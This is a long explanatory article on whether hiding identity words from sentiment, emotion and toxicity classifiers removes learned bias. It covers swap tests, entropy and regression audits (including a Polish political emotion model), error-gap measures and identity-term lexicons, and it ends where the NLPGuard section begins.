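# Fairness through unawareness in text models: does withholding identity words remove learned bias, and what does it cost in accuracy?

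## What it means to keep identity words from a text model

Fairness through unawareness is the view that a model is fair if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes such as sex, race or religion. For a text model, this means withholding the names and group labels that reveal whom a sentence is about. The rule addresses a defect that is easy to reproduce. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) tested a sentiment model, which rates how positive or negative a text is, on short sentences that differed only in the singer they named. On a scale from −1 to +1, the model scored "I hate Katy Perry" at −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" at −0.60. Only the verb expresses sentiment, and it is the same in both sentences, so the half-point gap comes from the name.

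Group words can have a much larger effect. A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to make others leave a discussion. Garg, Perot and colleagues reported in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) that one such classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

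The obvious way to repair a biased text model is to hide identity words from it. This may remove the bias, or the bias may persist through the rest of the sentence. Hiding a word may also make the model less accurate if the word carried information useful for its predictions.

Identity terms are words or names that state or signal a person's group, such as "gay", "Muslim", "she" or a politician's surname. Because names can signal nationality, *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) tests models by replacing the nationalities mentioned in questions with names typical of the country. A swap test checks for bias by changing only the identity term in a sentence and comparing the model's outputs. The comparison is fair only if the term should make no difference, so someone has to decide which sentences to swap. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" ought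 to score differently. Garg and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which internet users often mean "That's so gay" as an insult but don't use "That's so straight" that way.

### What the models predict

A sentiment model may return a class (positive, neutral or negative) or a number. Some models judge a text as a whole, while others judge how it presents one particular person, which is called target-oriented sentiment classification. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) uses the template "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", which should get the same label whichever politician's name replaces X.

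Emotion models make finer distinctions. Many sort texts into classes such as joy or anger, but researchers don't agree on how many classes there are. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, describe the usual lists. Ekman, who worked from facial expressions, identified six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise), and Plutchik added anticipation and trust. The more recent GoEmotions scheme has 27. Other models predict positions on numerical scales. Valence is how positive or negative a text is, and arousal is how calm or excited its emotion is. Rage and quiet grief both have low valence, but rage has high arousal. Plisiecki (2024), in *Eradicating Social Biases in Sentiment Analysis using Semantic Blinding*, uses the GoEmotions dataset of about 58,000 Reddit comments, labelled with emotion classes, and EmoBank, which has 10,062 English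 sentences rated for valence, arousal and a third dimension, dominance.

Bias shows up differently depending on whether the model outputs a score or a class. Any influence a name has will change a score, if only slightly, but it changes a class only when it pushes the text across a boundary, such as the one between neutral and negative. A classifier can therefore pass a swap test on strongly worded sentences and fail it on mild ones, which are closer to the boundary.

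It also matters whose emotion the model is supposed to predict. EmoBank's annotators rated each sentence from both the writer's and the reader's perspective. When a model predicts what readers feel, the name of a widely hated politician lowers the correct rating, so ignoring the name makes the model less accurate. Most work on bias assumes that the model should instead record the emotion the text expresses, in which case the name's influence is an error.

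### How bias gets into a trained model

The Polish model that Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues audited in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) is a good example of how researchers build such systems. The team selected 10,000 texts, most for their emotional wording, from about 1.25 million snippets of social media posts by politicians, journalists, organisations and ordinary users. Twenty psychology students who knew Polish politics well rated the texts on five-point scales for six emotions, valence and arousal. Five students rated each text, and the average of their ratings became its label.

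The team then took a transformer, a type of neural network, that had already learned the statistical patterns of Polish from a large body of text (pretraining). They added an output layer that returns scores and trained the network to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the annotators' averages (fine-tuning). Both stages can introduce bias.

In fine-tuning, bias enters through the labels. Suppose the annotators dislike a politician and rate posts about that politician a little lower than similar posts about someone else. Nothing else in the wording explains the difference, so a model trained on these ratings learns to associate the name with lower scores. Plisiecki and colleagues think this is the most likely source of the political bias in their own model, in which a surname could shift the valence of a text by up to 6 points on a 100-point scale. They had told the annotators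 to rate the emotion they read in the text and not their own reaction, but the bias remained. A short questionnaire on the annotators' politics did not settle whether their views were linked to the model's bias. The team also cites a study by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, which found that people coding political texts were more likely to see support for immigration in a sentence if they believed a left-wing party had written it.

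A model can learn a misleading association even when every training label is correct. Garg and colleagues cite a finding by Dixon and others that "gay" occurred relatively often in the toxic examples of a training set. A model trained on such a set can learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity, and a better-balanced team of annotators would not prevent this.

Pretraining introduces bias before anyone has rated a text. A network learns the meanings of words, including names, from the words that tend to surround them. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that if a person's name often appears in negative contexts, the model may come to associate the name itself with negativity. Elbouanani and colleagues prompted seven existing large language models instead of training a classifier on new ratings, and the predicted sentiment still varied with the politician's name in every model and language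 they tried. They suspect the training data is the cause, but they could not confirm this because the corpora are unavailable.

How well a remedy works depends on how the bias entered the model. Removing texts about a politician from the labelled set prevents the model from learning annotators' opinions from the labels on those texts. It doesn't remove what the network learned in pretraining, and Plisiecki and colleagues warn that this earlier knowledge could interact with the annotations and make the bias harder to remove.

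Simpler tools don't use pretraining. VADER, for example, combines rules for negation and emphasis with a lexicon, which is a list of words with an emotion rating for each. But those ratings still come from people, and *Automated Ableism* (2023) reports that just adding certain disability terms to a sentence lowers VADER's score.

### From a dropped column to a hidden word

Researchers first discussed unawareness for decisions based on tables. A lender's records might have one row per applicant and a column each for income, address and sex, and the lender makes a model unaware of sex by dropping that column. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) defined this formally in *Counterfactual Fairness*. If A stands for the protected attributes, X for everything else on record and Ŷ for the prediction, then any rule that computes Ŷ from X alone satisfies fairness through unawareness. Dwork, Hardt and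 colleagues (2011) had already called the same idea "fairness through blindness" in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Neither team recommended it. Dwork and colleagues list it as a defence that fails, in an appendix that catalogues forms of discrimination, and Kusner and colleagues state it on the way to a stricter definition of their own. A recent survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) by Wang, Yin and colleagues, adds that unawareness means leaving the attribute out on purpose, as opposed to never having had it.

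Text conveys race through ordinary words rather than in a separate column, and the same word may or may not refer to race: "black" can describe a person in one sentence and a coat in the next. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore adapts the definition of fairness through unawareness for text, so that words associated with protected characteristics should play no part in the decision "unless necessary". The exception allows for cases such as "That's so gay", where the identity word may be needed to classify the sentence. It also means that two people can apply the definition carefully and still produce different lists of words to withhold.

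Identity words can be withheld from a text model in several ways. Pruning removes whole training texts that contain an identity term, but the model still receives any such terms in its users' input. Masking deletes the term or replaces it with a neutral token or name, in the training data, the input or both. An input mask removes only the terms on its list. Semantic blinding, Plisiecki's term, means designing a model to receive word-level emotion scores and grammar but none of the words.

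An early version of masking for text shows why a swap test is not enough to judge the result. Garg and colleagues replaced every identity term with one shared token, a method they called blindness. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then become the same sentence, so swapping the listed terms can never change the model's output. But the model can still tell that the sentence mentions some group, and it might rate all such sentences as more toxic than they are. The subgroup error gap, which is the difference between groups in how often a model makes a given kind of error, can reveal this problem if it is measured between comments that mention a group and comments that mention none. For example, the two sets of comments could be compared on false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the model wrongly flags.

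After the explicit signs of a person's group are removed, the group may also be recoverable from the remaining text or from the model's internal representations, the strings of numbers into which it converts a text. This is called leakage. Concept erasure addresses leakage inside the model by altering the representation so that a chosen attribute can no longer be recovered from it. Shao, Zhao and colleagues note in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) that most fairness research on text assumes the researcher knows each person's group. Their erasure method instead uses people's written descriptions of themselves.

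### People mentioned and people writing

Hiding identity words targets explicit bias, which *The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) defines as bias about the people a text mentions. Implicit bias, which is against the people who write the text, is harder to address. In the paper's example, two people look forward to visiting a friend's new home, and their messages differ only in style. A classifier labelled "Yes, I going to be a great guest" positive and "Yup, I goin to be a great guest" negative. Neither message contains an identity term, but "Yup" and "goin" are common among African American writers, and the classifier relied on them although they have nothing to do with sentiment.

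Removing a list of words does little to hide dialect, because dialect also shows in grammar. Dorn and colleagues studied African American Vernacular English, a rule-governed variety of English with features such as the habitual "be" in "I be out every Friday" and the missing verb in "She a nurse". Removing every such feature would mean rewriting the text in another dialect. The labels can also be wrong, because annotators from outside the community can record hostility the writer didn't express. For example, a white reader may take "You're a fool" as an insult when African American speakers often mean it as banter. Dorn and colleagues therefore had only African American annotators fluent in the dialect label the tweets with the most dialect features. Measured against those labels, the models they tested wrongly detected anger in the dialect at more than twice the rate for General American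 English.

The distinction between a text's author and its subject is less clear when people write about themselves, as in a résumé. Greco and colleagues cite Amazon's recruitment tool, which learned to downgrade résumés containing the word "women". Hiding that word removes a mention of gender but leaves the applicant's phrasing and career history in the text.

### The case for the remedy, and the objection from proxies

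*Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (2023) calls unawareness the simplest definition of fairness. That simplicity is useful in practice because a developer can explain the rule to a customer or a court in one sentence, and an auditor can check the list of withheld words and the model's inputs. The rule also fits the legal idea that nobody should be treated differently because of their group. The UK Equality Act, for instance, names nine protected characteristics, from age to sexual orientation. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) calls unawareness the only setting consistent with the law in domains that forbid the use of sensitive features, such as finance and health care.

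Developers can withhold identity words without knowing anyone's group, which helps where the law restricts collecting or using that information. Wang and colleagues cite the EU's data protection regulation and US rules that require creditors to be fair without collecting or using an applicant's race or sex. But without group data, developers cannot directly compare a model's error rates between groups of writers.

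The standard objection is that other features reveal the group. A proxy is a feature that is not an identity term but correlates with group membership, so a model can use it in the group's place. Dwork and colleagues call this "redundant encoding". In their example, deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a gay man's Facebook profile hardly hides that he is gay, because his friends' profiles point to it. An address is the proxy in redlining, the denial of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of color.

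Kusner and colleagues show that dropping a protected attribute can create unfairness. Suppose an insurer wants to predict accidents, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and makes people more likely to drive red cars, X. People of a certain race, A, drive red cars more often but are no more aggressive than anyone else. In the simplest linear version, X = αA + βU and Y = γU, which gives Y = (γ/β)(X − αA). A model given A can subtract the part of the car's colour that is due to race, and what remains measures aggression. Without A, the model must predict from colour alone, so it overestimates accidents for the group that drives red cars more often, and the insurer overcharges them.

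Text contains many words that reveal identity even when the identity words themselves are masked. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where the last word still identifies the religion after the first is masked. This biases a sentiment score only if the labels or the pretraining text associated "church" and "temple" with different sentiment.

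## Measuring the bias before removing anything

Anyone who plans to hide identity words from a model should first measure how much those words change its output. This measurement provides a baseline for evaluating the model after masking. The bias may also be too small to justify any loss of accuracy. Researchers use four main measures: the swap test, an entropy-based inconsistency score, a regression of the model's scores on group membership, and the subgroup error gap. These can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and masking reduces the first three to zero even when the model remains unfair.

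### The swap test

Let f(x) be the score a model gives to sentence x, and let x′ be the same sentence with a different identity term. The simplest result of a swap test is the difference f(x) − f(x′), such as the half-point between "I hate Katy Perry" and "I hate Rihanna". When a term has many possible replacements, Garg and colleagues average the absolute differences over all swapped versions of a sentence, and then over all sentences:

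swap gap = mean over x of [ mean over x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)| ]

Their unrepaired toxicity classifier had a swap gap of 0.140, on a scale from 0 to 1, on harmless forum comments. They used only comments of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer, because substitutions are more likely to make sense in short comments. They reported toxic comments separately, because an attack on one group may stop being an attack when the group changes.

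Absolute differences show how sensitive the model is to the term, but not which way the score moves. If replacing a man's name with a woman's raises the score by 0.1 in half the sentences and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, the swap gap is 0.1 but the average signed difference is zero. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, keep the sign to see which gender a model favours. Reporting both figures makes sense because a model can treat individuals inconsistently without favouring either group overall.

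### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) reports an early large-scale swap test of sentiment models. Its Equity Evaluation Corpus contains 8,640 English sentences built from eleven templates. Seven templates include an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and four don't, as in "I talked to Latoya yesterday". Each sentence refers to a person either by one of 40 first names, half common among African Americans and half among European Americans, or by a phrase from one of ten matched pairs such as "my mom" and "my dad".

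The corpus served as a hidden test in a 2018 competition, for which 50 teams submitted 219 systems. Each system predicted either the valence of a tweet or the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness in it, from 0 to 1. The teams ran their systems on the extra sentences without knowing what they were for. Kiritchenko and Mohammad then compared 1,584 pairs of scores per system for gender and 144 for race, using a paired t-test:

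t = mean(Δ) / (s / √n)

Δ is the difference within a pair, s is the standard deviation of those differences and n is the number of pairs. A large t means the differences are consistently in one direction. Running 438 such tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce many false alarms, so they divided the threshold by 438, a Bonferroni correction.

Depending on the task, about three quarters or more of the systems consistently gave higher scores to one gender. The pattern for race was more uniform. Of the 36 systems that predicted valence, 29 rated sentences with African American names as less positive, and 35 of the 46 sadness systems rated them as sadder. Most of the differences were small. Among systems with a significant bias, the average difference was at most 0.03, but the largest difference for a single pair was 0.34.

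A system could show no significant gender bias and still be very sensitive to gender, because differences in opposite directions could cancel out. On the anger task, the systems with no significant bias had average differences of about 0.04 in each direction, more than twice as large as those of the systems with a significant bias. Most of the systems with no significant bias were also poor at predicting the emotion in real tweets.

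Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple baseline that learned only from the words in the competition's training tweets. It also showed small biases, so labelled tweets can introduce some bias without any pretraining. When two scores differ, we cannot tell from the corpus which one is wrong, because its sentences are not labelled with correct intensity ratings.

### Better controls in newer swap tests

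Template sentences are short and repetitive. *BTC-SAM* (2025) uses language models to write more varied test sentences for sentiment models and then rewrite each one for another group. The rewriting model is prompted to change every contextual reference to the group, so it can alter more than one word. If a sentence contains no identity term, such as one about a confident CEO, it stays unchanged, and comparing two identical sentences can't reveal bias.

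Stating the group outright can also distort the result. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) inserted racial adjectives into sentences and had language models classify their sentiment. Most of the models they fine-tuned misread positive and neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences mentioned White people than on average across groups. The team suspects, but has not proved, that the models were reacting to unusual wording, since American writers often mention that someone is Black but seldom that someone is White. If this explanation is right, a test that uses "White" and "Black" partly measures how unusual each phrase is. First names avoid the problem, although they may also suggest age or social class.

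Bias is also harder to measure in large language models because almost any edit can change their answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence in each question, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

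Their solution is to pair every swap with a paraphrase x″ that alters about the same share of the tokens. If d measures how far apart two outputs are, the effect of the identity term is what remains after subtraction:

excess effect = mean over x of [ d(f(x), f(x′)) − d(f(x), f(x″)) ]

The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the identity swap does. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to repeat an earlier study that had found clinical models sensitive to gender and writing style. Only 5 of their 120 tests were significant, and none of the five involved gender.

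Repeating the same prompt is a weaker control than paraphrasing it, because repetition measures the randomness in a model's answers but not the model's sensitivity to wording. In the clinical study, 14 of 24 effects exceeded this randomness, but 12 of those 14 disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases.

The stricter method can still find bias. Yang and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the odds the model assigned to that answer) by about 0.5. But the answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than it did after a paraphrase, because the model was usually far too certain for a shift of that size to change its answer. An auditor who counted only changed answers would have found almost no bias. A null result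 also needs careful interpretation, because a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes a real bias harder to detect.

Swapping names within a group is another control. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, changes both the gender word and the first name in its main test. For two of the models, it also replaces a name with another associated with the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". Any effect of that change cannot be due to gender.

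*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tests other details alongside names. In one example, a language model changes its advice from "buy" to "hold" when the analyst is a blogger rather than a JP Morgan employee, although the company's finances stay the same. Comparisons like this can show whether a model is unusually sensitive to names or easily swayed in general.

Many studies calculate effect size by dividing the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which swaps the gender, job role or education of simulated survey respondents, estimates that this ratio averages about 0.09 with 100 respondents even when a swap has no effect. The ratio also becomes large when every respondent shifts by the same tiny amount, so readers need the raw shift too.

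### Entropy across many names

Pairwise differences become unwieldy when a test uses hundreds of names and the model returns classes instead of scores. Elbouanani and colleagues, who compared how language models label sentences about different politicians, introduced a score for this case. They put every name into the same sentence, collect the predicted labels and compute their entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of positive, neutral and negative labels for sentence i, then

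H(Yᵢ) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

where a label that never occurs contributes zero. The inconsistency score, IC, is the average over all m sentences:

IC = (1/m) × [ H(Y₁) + H(Y₂) + … + H(Yₘ) ]

Suppose a test puts ten names, one at a time, into the same sentence, and the model labels eight versions positive and two neutral. The entropy of the labels is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8) − (0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits. It would be zero if all ten labels were the same. With three possible labels, the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, when all three are equally common.

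The score does not show the direction of the bias, since eight negative labels and two neutral ones would also give 0.72 bits. It also does not depend on whose names received the unusual label, so a model that reacts to names at random can score as badly as one that favours a party.

*Counter-GAP* (2023), a gender-bias test based on ambiguous pronouns, handles a similar problem by subtracting the inconsistency within a gender from the inconsistency across genders. The same subtraction works for entropy. If the ten names are split evenly between parties A and B, and both neutral labels fall in party B, the entropy is 0 within party A and 0.97 within party B, for an average of 0.49. Subtracting this from the 0.72 for all ten names leaves 0.24 bits associated with party. If each party has one neutral label, the entropy within each is also 0.72, so the difference is 0.

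Even the first result would be weak evidence of party bias, because both neutral labels would fall in the same party 44% of the time by chance. After one name gets a neutral label, four of the other nine names belong to the same party.

### Regression and the permutation test

The same reasoning applies to numerical scores. A regression estimates how much of the variation in a model's scores lines up with group membership, and a permutation test estimates how often chance would produce an equally good fit. For politicians' names, the regression is

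valence = baseline + party effect + gender effect + remainder

The share of variance the regression explains is R² = 1 − (variation in the remainders / total variation in valence). The permutation test repeatedly shuffles the valence scores among the politicians and refits the regression. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the regression fits at least as well as it did on the real data. The test doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve, which is useful when there are only a few names.

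Plisiecki and colleagues used this method to audit their Polish emotion model. The 20 students who annotated its training texts had an average age of about 24, and 80% were women. They agreed only moderately on valence, with an intraclass correlation of 0.60 (1 would mean perfect agreement). The model was accurate by the usual standard, since its valence predictions correlated at 0.87 with the annotators' average ratings on texts held back from training.

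The team chose 24 well-known politicians who had appeared in trust polls in late 2023. They belonged to five parties or coalitions that together received over 96% of the vote in that year's parliamentary election. The model rated each politician's name alone, in a neutral sentence, and in a politically charged sentence. The names alone received valence scores from 42.3 to 56.6 on the 100-point scale.

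The regressions weighted each politician by the number of training texts that mentioned them. Two politicians appeared in none and so had zero weight, which left 22. The party effects below are differences in valence relative to the ruling right-wing coalition, Zjednoczona Prawica.

| | Bare names | Neutral sentences | Political sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trzecia Droga (centre-right) | +5.7 | +9.1 | +2.7 |
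| Konfederacja (right to far right) | +6.2 | +8.4 | +2.6 |
| Koalicja Obywatelska (centre) | +5.8 | +3.7 | +2.3 |
| Nowa Lewica (left) | +3.0 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| Being a woman | +9.8 | +10.1 | +1.9 |
| Variance explained by party and gender | 66.5% | 52.0% | 66.2% |
| Permutation p-value | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.018 |

Every opposition party scored above the ruling coalition for every kind of stimulus. The differences were smallest in political sentences, which contained words that carry emotion themselves, such as "support" and "against". But party and gender explained about as much of the variation there as for bare names. Standardised effects can hide how much smaller the differences are in political sentences. The gap between the ruling coalition and Koalicja Obywatelska shrinks from 5.5 points for bare names (in a regression without gender) to 2.3 in political sentences. In standard deviations,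 it grows from 1.55 to 1.87 because scores for political sentences are less spread out.

#### How strong the Polish evidence is

The percentages are inflated, because with 22 politicians and five explanatory variables, even variables unrelated to valence would explain roughly 24% of the variance on average. Adjusting for this lowers the three figures to 54.7%, 37.0% and 55.6%.

Gender is a bigger problem, because the sample included only two women. Party alone explained 48.5% of the variance in the valence of bare names, with a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold. Adding gender lowered the p-value to 0.008. The team included gender because this combination of variables had the highest adjusted R² of those they tried, and choosing a model that way tends to make its p-value too low. A Bonferroni correction for three kinds of stimulus would set the threshold at about 0.017, and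 only the result for bare names would pass.

The team checked two other explanations. The model might have picked up the public's general opinion of each politician, so they added the ratings from the trust polls. Trust alone explained 19.5% of the variance, and adding it to party and gender raised the total only from 65.5% to 67.2% in this set of regressions, which is no improvement after adjustment. (The published tables give the party-and-gender figure for bare names as both 66.5% and 65.5%.)

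The bias might also have arisen because some politicians appeared in more negative texts. The average rating of the training texts that mentioned a politician explained 17.5% of the variance by itself, but almost none beyond what party and gender explained. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that how the texts portrayed the politicians did not cause the bias. This check is hard to interpret because the ratings reflect both what the texts expressed and any bias among the annotators. If biased ratings had taught the model to favour some politicians, the average rating should have captured part of that effect. The average was also noisy because half the politicians appeared in no more than about eight texts.

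A questionnaire sent to the annotators five months after they finished does little to explain the bias. According to the preprint by Plisiecki and colleagues, 15 of the 20 annotators answered its two questions. All 15 agreed that gay and lesbian people should be free to live as they wish, 13 of them strongly. On whether the government should reduce income differences, five agreed, five disagreed and five were neutral. If socially progressive views had driven the bias, the left-wing Nowa Lewica should have scored well above the far-right Konfederacja, but it scored lower on all three kinds of stimulus. Dislike of the government would fit the results better, but the questionnaire had no question about that.

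The audit compared politicians only with one another. Adding invented surnames would have shown how much the model's scores vary between names for which it has learned no associations. Differences between politicians of the same party partly show this variation, because they end up in the regression's residual. The audit gives good evidence that the model's output depends on which politician a text names, and weaker evidence that party explains the pattern. Retraining the model without the texts that mentioned these politicians weakened the link between its scores and party, which supports the view that the labelled texts were one source of the bias.

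### The subgroup error gap

The measures so far need only the model's output. The subgroup error gap also needs the correct answers, and it uses texts that people actually wrote. For a toxicity classifier, the false positive rate for group g is

FPR(g) = harmless texts about g that the model flags / all harmless texts about g

and the gap between groups g and h is FPR(g) − FPR(h). If a classifier flags 120 of 1,000 harmless comments that mention Muslims and 30 of 1,000 that mention Christians, the gap is 9 percentage points. The true positive rate, which is the share of toxic texts that the model correctly flags, gives a gap in the same way. For a numerical output such as valence, the equivalent is the difference between groups in average signed error, or prediction minus correct rating.

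An error rate depends on the threshold at which the classifier flags a text. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) avoids this by using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It compares texts that mention a group with all the others, which it calls the background. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) applies the resulting three scores to hate speech:

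- The subgroup AUC uses only texts that mention the group. A low value means that the model cannot tell hateful mentions from harmless ones.
- The background-positive, subgroup-negative AUC compares hateful background texts with harmless texts about the group. A low value means that harmless mentions often score as high as real hate speech.
- The background-negative, subgroup-positive AUC compares harmless background texts with hateful texts about the group. A low value means that the model underrates hatred aimed at the group.

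Error rates can also expose faults that a swap test would miss. If a model wrongly labels a neutral sentence negative whatever name it contains, its swap gap is zero. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tested five language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and a small Llama 3.1, on 7,323 tweets that annotators had labelled neutral. The models labelled between 62.5% and 90.2% of them positive or negative.

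The main weakness of an error gap is that it depends on labels. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, point out that a deployed system has no correct answers to compare with. Where labels do exist, they may contain the bias being measured, and a model that learned this bias from them would show little error. Measuring the bias then requires new ratings, for example from annotators who see the text with the name hidden.

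An error gap does not prove that a model responds to group membership, because texts about two groups differ in topic, length and difficulty as well as in identity terms. Chen, Ji and Evans compared error gaps with swap gaps in two neural networks that predicted people's occupations from online biographies. The swap gap was closer to zero than the error gap for nearly every occupation, and for a few, including pastor and DJ, the two measures pointed towards different genders.

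### Why a masked model always passes the swap test

Let m be a mask that replaces every listed identity term with the same token, and let g be the model that receives the masked text. The whole system is then f(x) = g(m(x)). Take any sentence x and swap one listed term for another to get x′. The mask turns both terms into the same token, so m(x) = m(x′), and therefore

f(x) = g(m(x)) = g(m(x′)) = f(x′)

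The difference is zero for every sentence and every g, whether or not g is fair. Suppose g gives the lowest possible valence to any text that contains the word "mosque". "Ahmed met a friend at the mosque" and "Adam met a friend at the mosque" become identical after masking, so both get that lowest score. The system passes the swap test while rating texts about Muslims as more negative than they are.

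Two of the other measures fail in the same way. If every name in a sentence produces the same input, every predicted label is the same and the entropy is zero. In a regression like the Polish one, every politician would get the same valence in a given sentence, leaving no variation for party to explain. The error gap can still reveal a problem because real texts about different groups differ in more than their identity terms.

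Chen, Ji and Evans demonstrated this with an occupation classifier that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. They trained it on a collection of nearly 400,000 biographies and then multiplied the weights of explicitly gendered words by a number w. Setting w to zero, which has the same effect as removing those words from the input, made the swap gap exactly zero for all 28 occupations. For most occupations, however, the classifier still recognised members of one gender more often than members of the other.

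The masked toxicity classifier that Garg and colleagues trained shows a similar pattern. Masking reduced its swap gap from 0.140 to zero. The share of harmless comments it classified correctly also varied less between identity terms, with the average difference falling from 0.084 to 0.039. For toxic comments, however, this difference grew from 0.082 to 0.114. The masked classifier gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same toxicity score of 0.61, so it flagged both harmless sentences at the usual threshold of 0.5.

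The proof covers only swaps between terms that the mask hides. When Garg and colleagues swapped identity terms that were not on the training list, masking barely changed the gap, from 0.091 to 0.090. Swapping unlisted terms is therefore a useful way to check whether the list is complete, as is rewriting every reference to a group, including words such as "church" and "temple".

Pruning gives no such guarantee, because a pruned model still receives names in its input, so a swap test of it remains informative. Semantic blinding is closer to masking, because two names with the same grammatical role and no emotion ratings should be indistinguishable to the blinded model. *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding* tested such a model on the Polish data.

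Krishna and colleagues offer a partial substitute for the error gap when a masked model has no reliable labels. They calculate how much a small change in each word's numerical representation affects the output, and give more weight to words that reveal a person's gender. If the weights come from a list of gendered words and the mask hides every word on the list, the result is again zero. But the weights can also come from a second classifier trained to predict gender from the text, which can pick up words such as "volleyball" that no list of identity terms would include.

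## Choosing identity words and removing them from the training data

To train a model without identity words, a developer must decide which words count as identity words and whether to delete them, replace them or discard every text that contains them. In tests on toxicity, sentiment and occupation models, removing the words usually reduced accuracy only slightly. But a model trained without them can still make far more errors about some groups than others.

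### Finding the words

Early studies of toxicity classifiers used short, hand-compiled lists of identity words. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) used about 50 common terms for gender, ethnicity, religion, age and disability. Garg and colleagues used the same terms to test blindness, masking 35 and keeping 12 for testing. They also kept three two-word terms for testing because their mask replaced only one word at a time.

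Short lists miss most of the identity words that affect a model. Greco and colleagues extracted the 400 words that pushed a toxicity classifier most strongly towards calling a comment toxic. Two experts reviewed these words and judged that 72 and 66 of them, respectively, referred to a protected characteristic, but a dictionary of 51 terms from earlier research contained only 9 of the 400.

Klu and Sethi (*TIDE*, 2023) built a much larger list at Google, a lexicon of 15,123 English identity terms called TIDAL. They started with about 1,400 base terms from sources such as United Nations population tables and glossaries by LGBTQ organisations. Language experts then added plurals, common misspellings and combinations such as "trans folks". Each entry records which group the term refers to, whether people use it as an insult, and whether it has another meaning.

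The last field is for words such as "black". Klu and Sethi's software tries to tell whether such a word describes a person ("black voters") or a thing ("black desk"). They tested it on online comments in which people had marked the mentions of identity groups, and measured F1, a score that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of mentions found. Matching whole words against the lexicon scored 91.1%, better than matching strings of letters, which would find "Asian" inside "Caucasian". Checking the meaning lowered the score because the software wrongly discarded many real identity terms.

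Simple word matching is usually the better choice for masking. Masking "black" in "a black desk" removes a detail that rarely affects sentiment or toxicity, while missing an identity term leaves the bias attached to it in place. The case for simple matching is weaker when the ambiguous word matters to the task, as "black" would in reviews of clothing.

Klu and Sethi also tested whether a longer list produces a fairer model. They trained toxicity classifiers to give a comment the same score with and without its identity terms, then measured how often removing the terms still changed the verdict. For comments about homosexuality, this rate fell from the original model's by 0.30 percentage points with a short keyword list and by 0.74 points with TIDAL, the longer list. Across all comments, it rose by 0.37 points with the short list and 0.08 points with TIDAL. The longer list did better in both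 cases, but the effects were tiny.

TIDAL covers only race and nationality, religion, and gender and sexuality, so it has no terms for age or disability. It also omits words that merely imply a group, such as "temple" or "kinky hair", which Klu and Sethi left for later work. A lexicon of group terms would miss the politicians' names that caused the bias in the Polish emotion model.

In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) automatically extended a short list of identity words, including names. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. For a known pair such as "man" and "woman", the method finds the ten words closest to each and forms every possible pair between the two sets. It keeps a pair only if the two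 words' 500 nearest neighbours overlap enough. From "Trump" and "Biden", it found "Palin" and "Hillary". It also produced "boy" and "person", so someone still has to check the list before using it, because masking "person" would remove a word that identifies no group.

Spelling rules differ between languages too. Polish surnames change their endings with grammatical case, so a search for the whole word "Kaczyński" misses "Kaczyńskiego". Matching part of a word works better here than matching whole words, the reverse of the "Caucasian" case.

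### NLPGuard: removing the words a model relies on

A developer can also start with an existing model and find which identity words influence it. Greco and colleagues built NLPGuard to do this in three steps.

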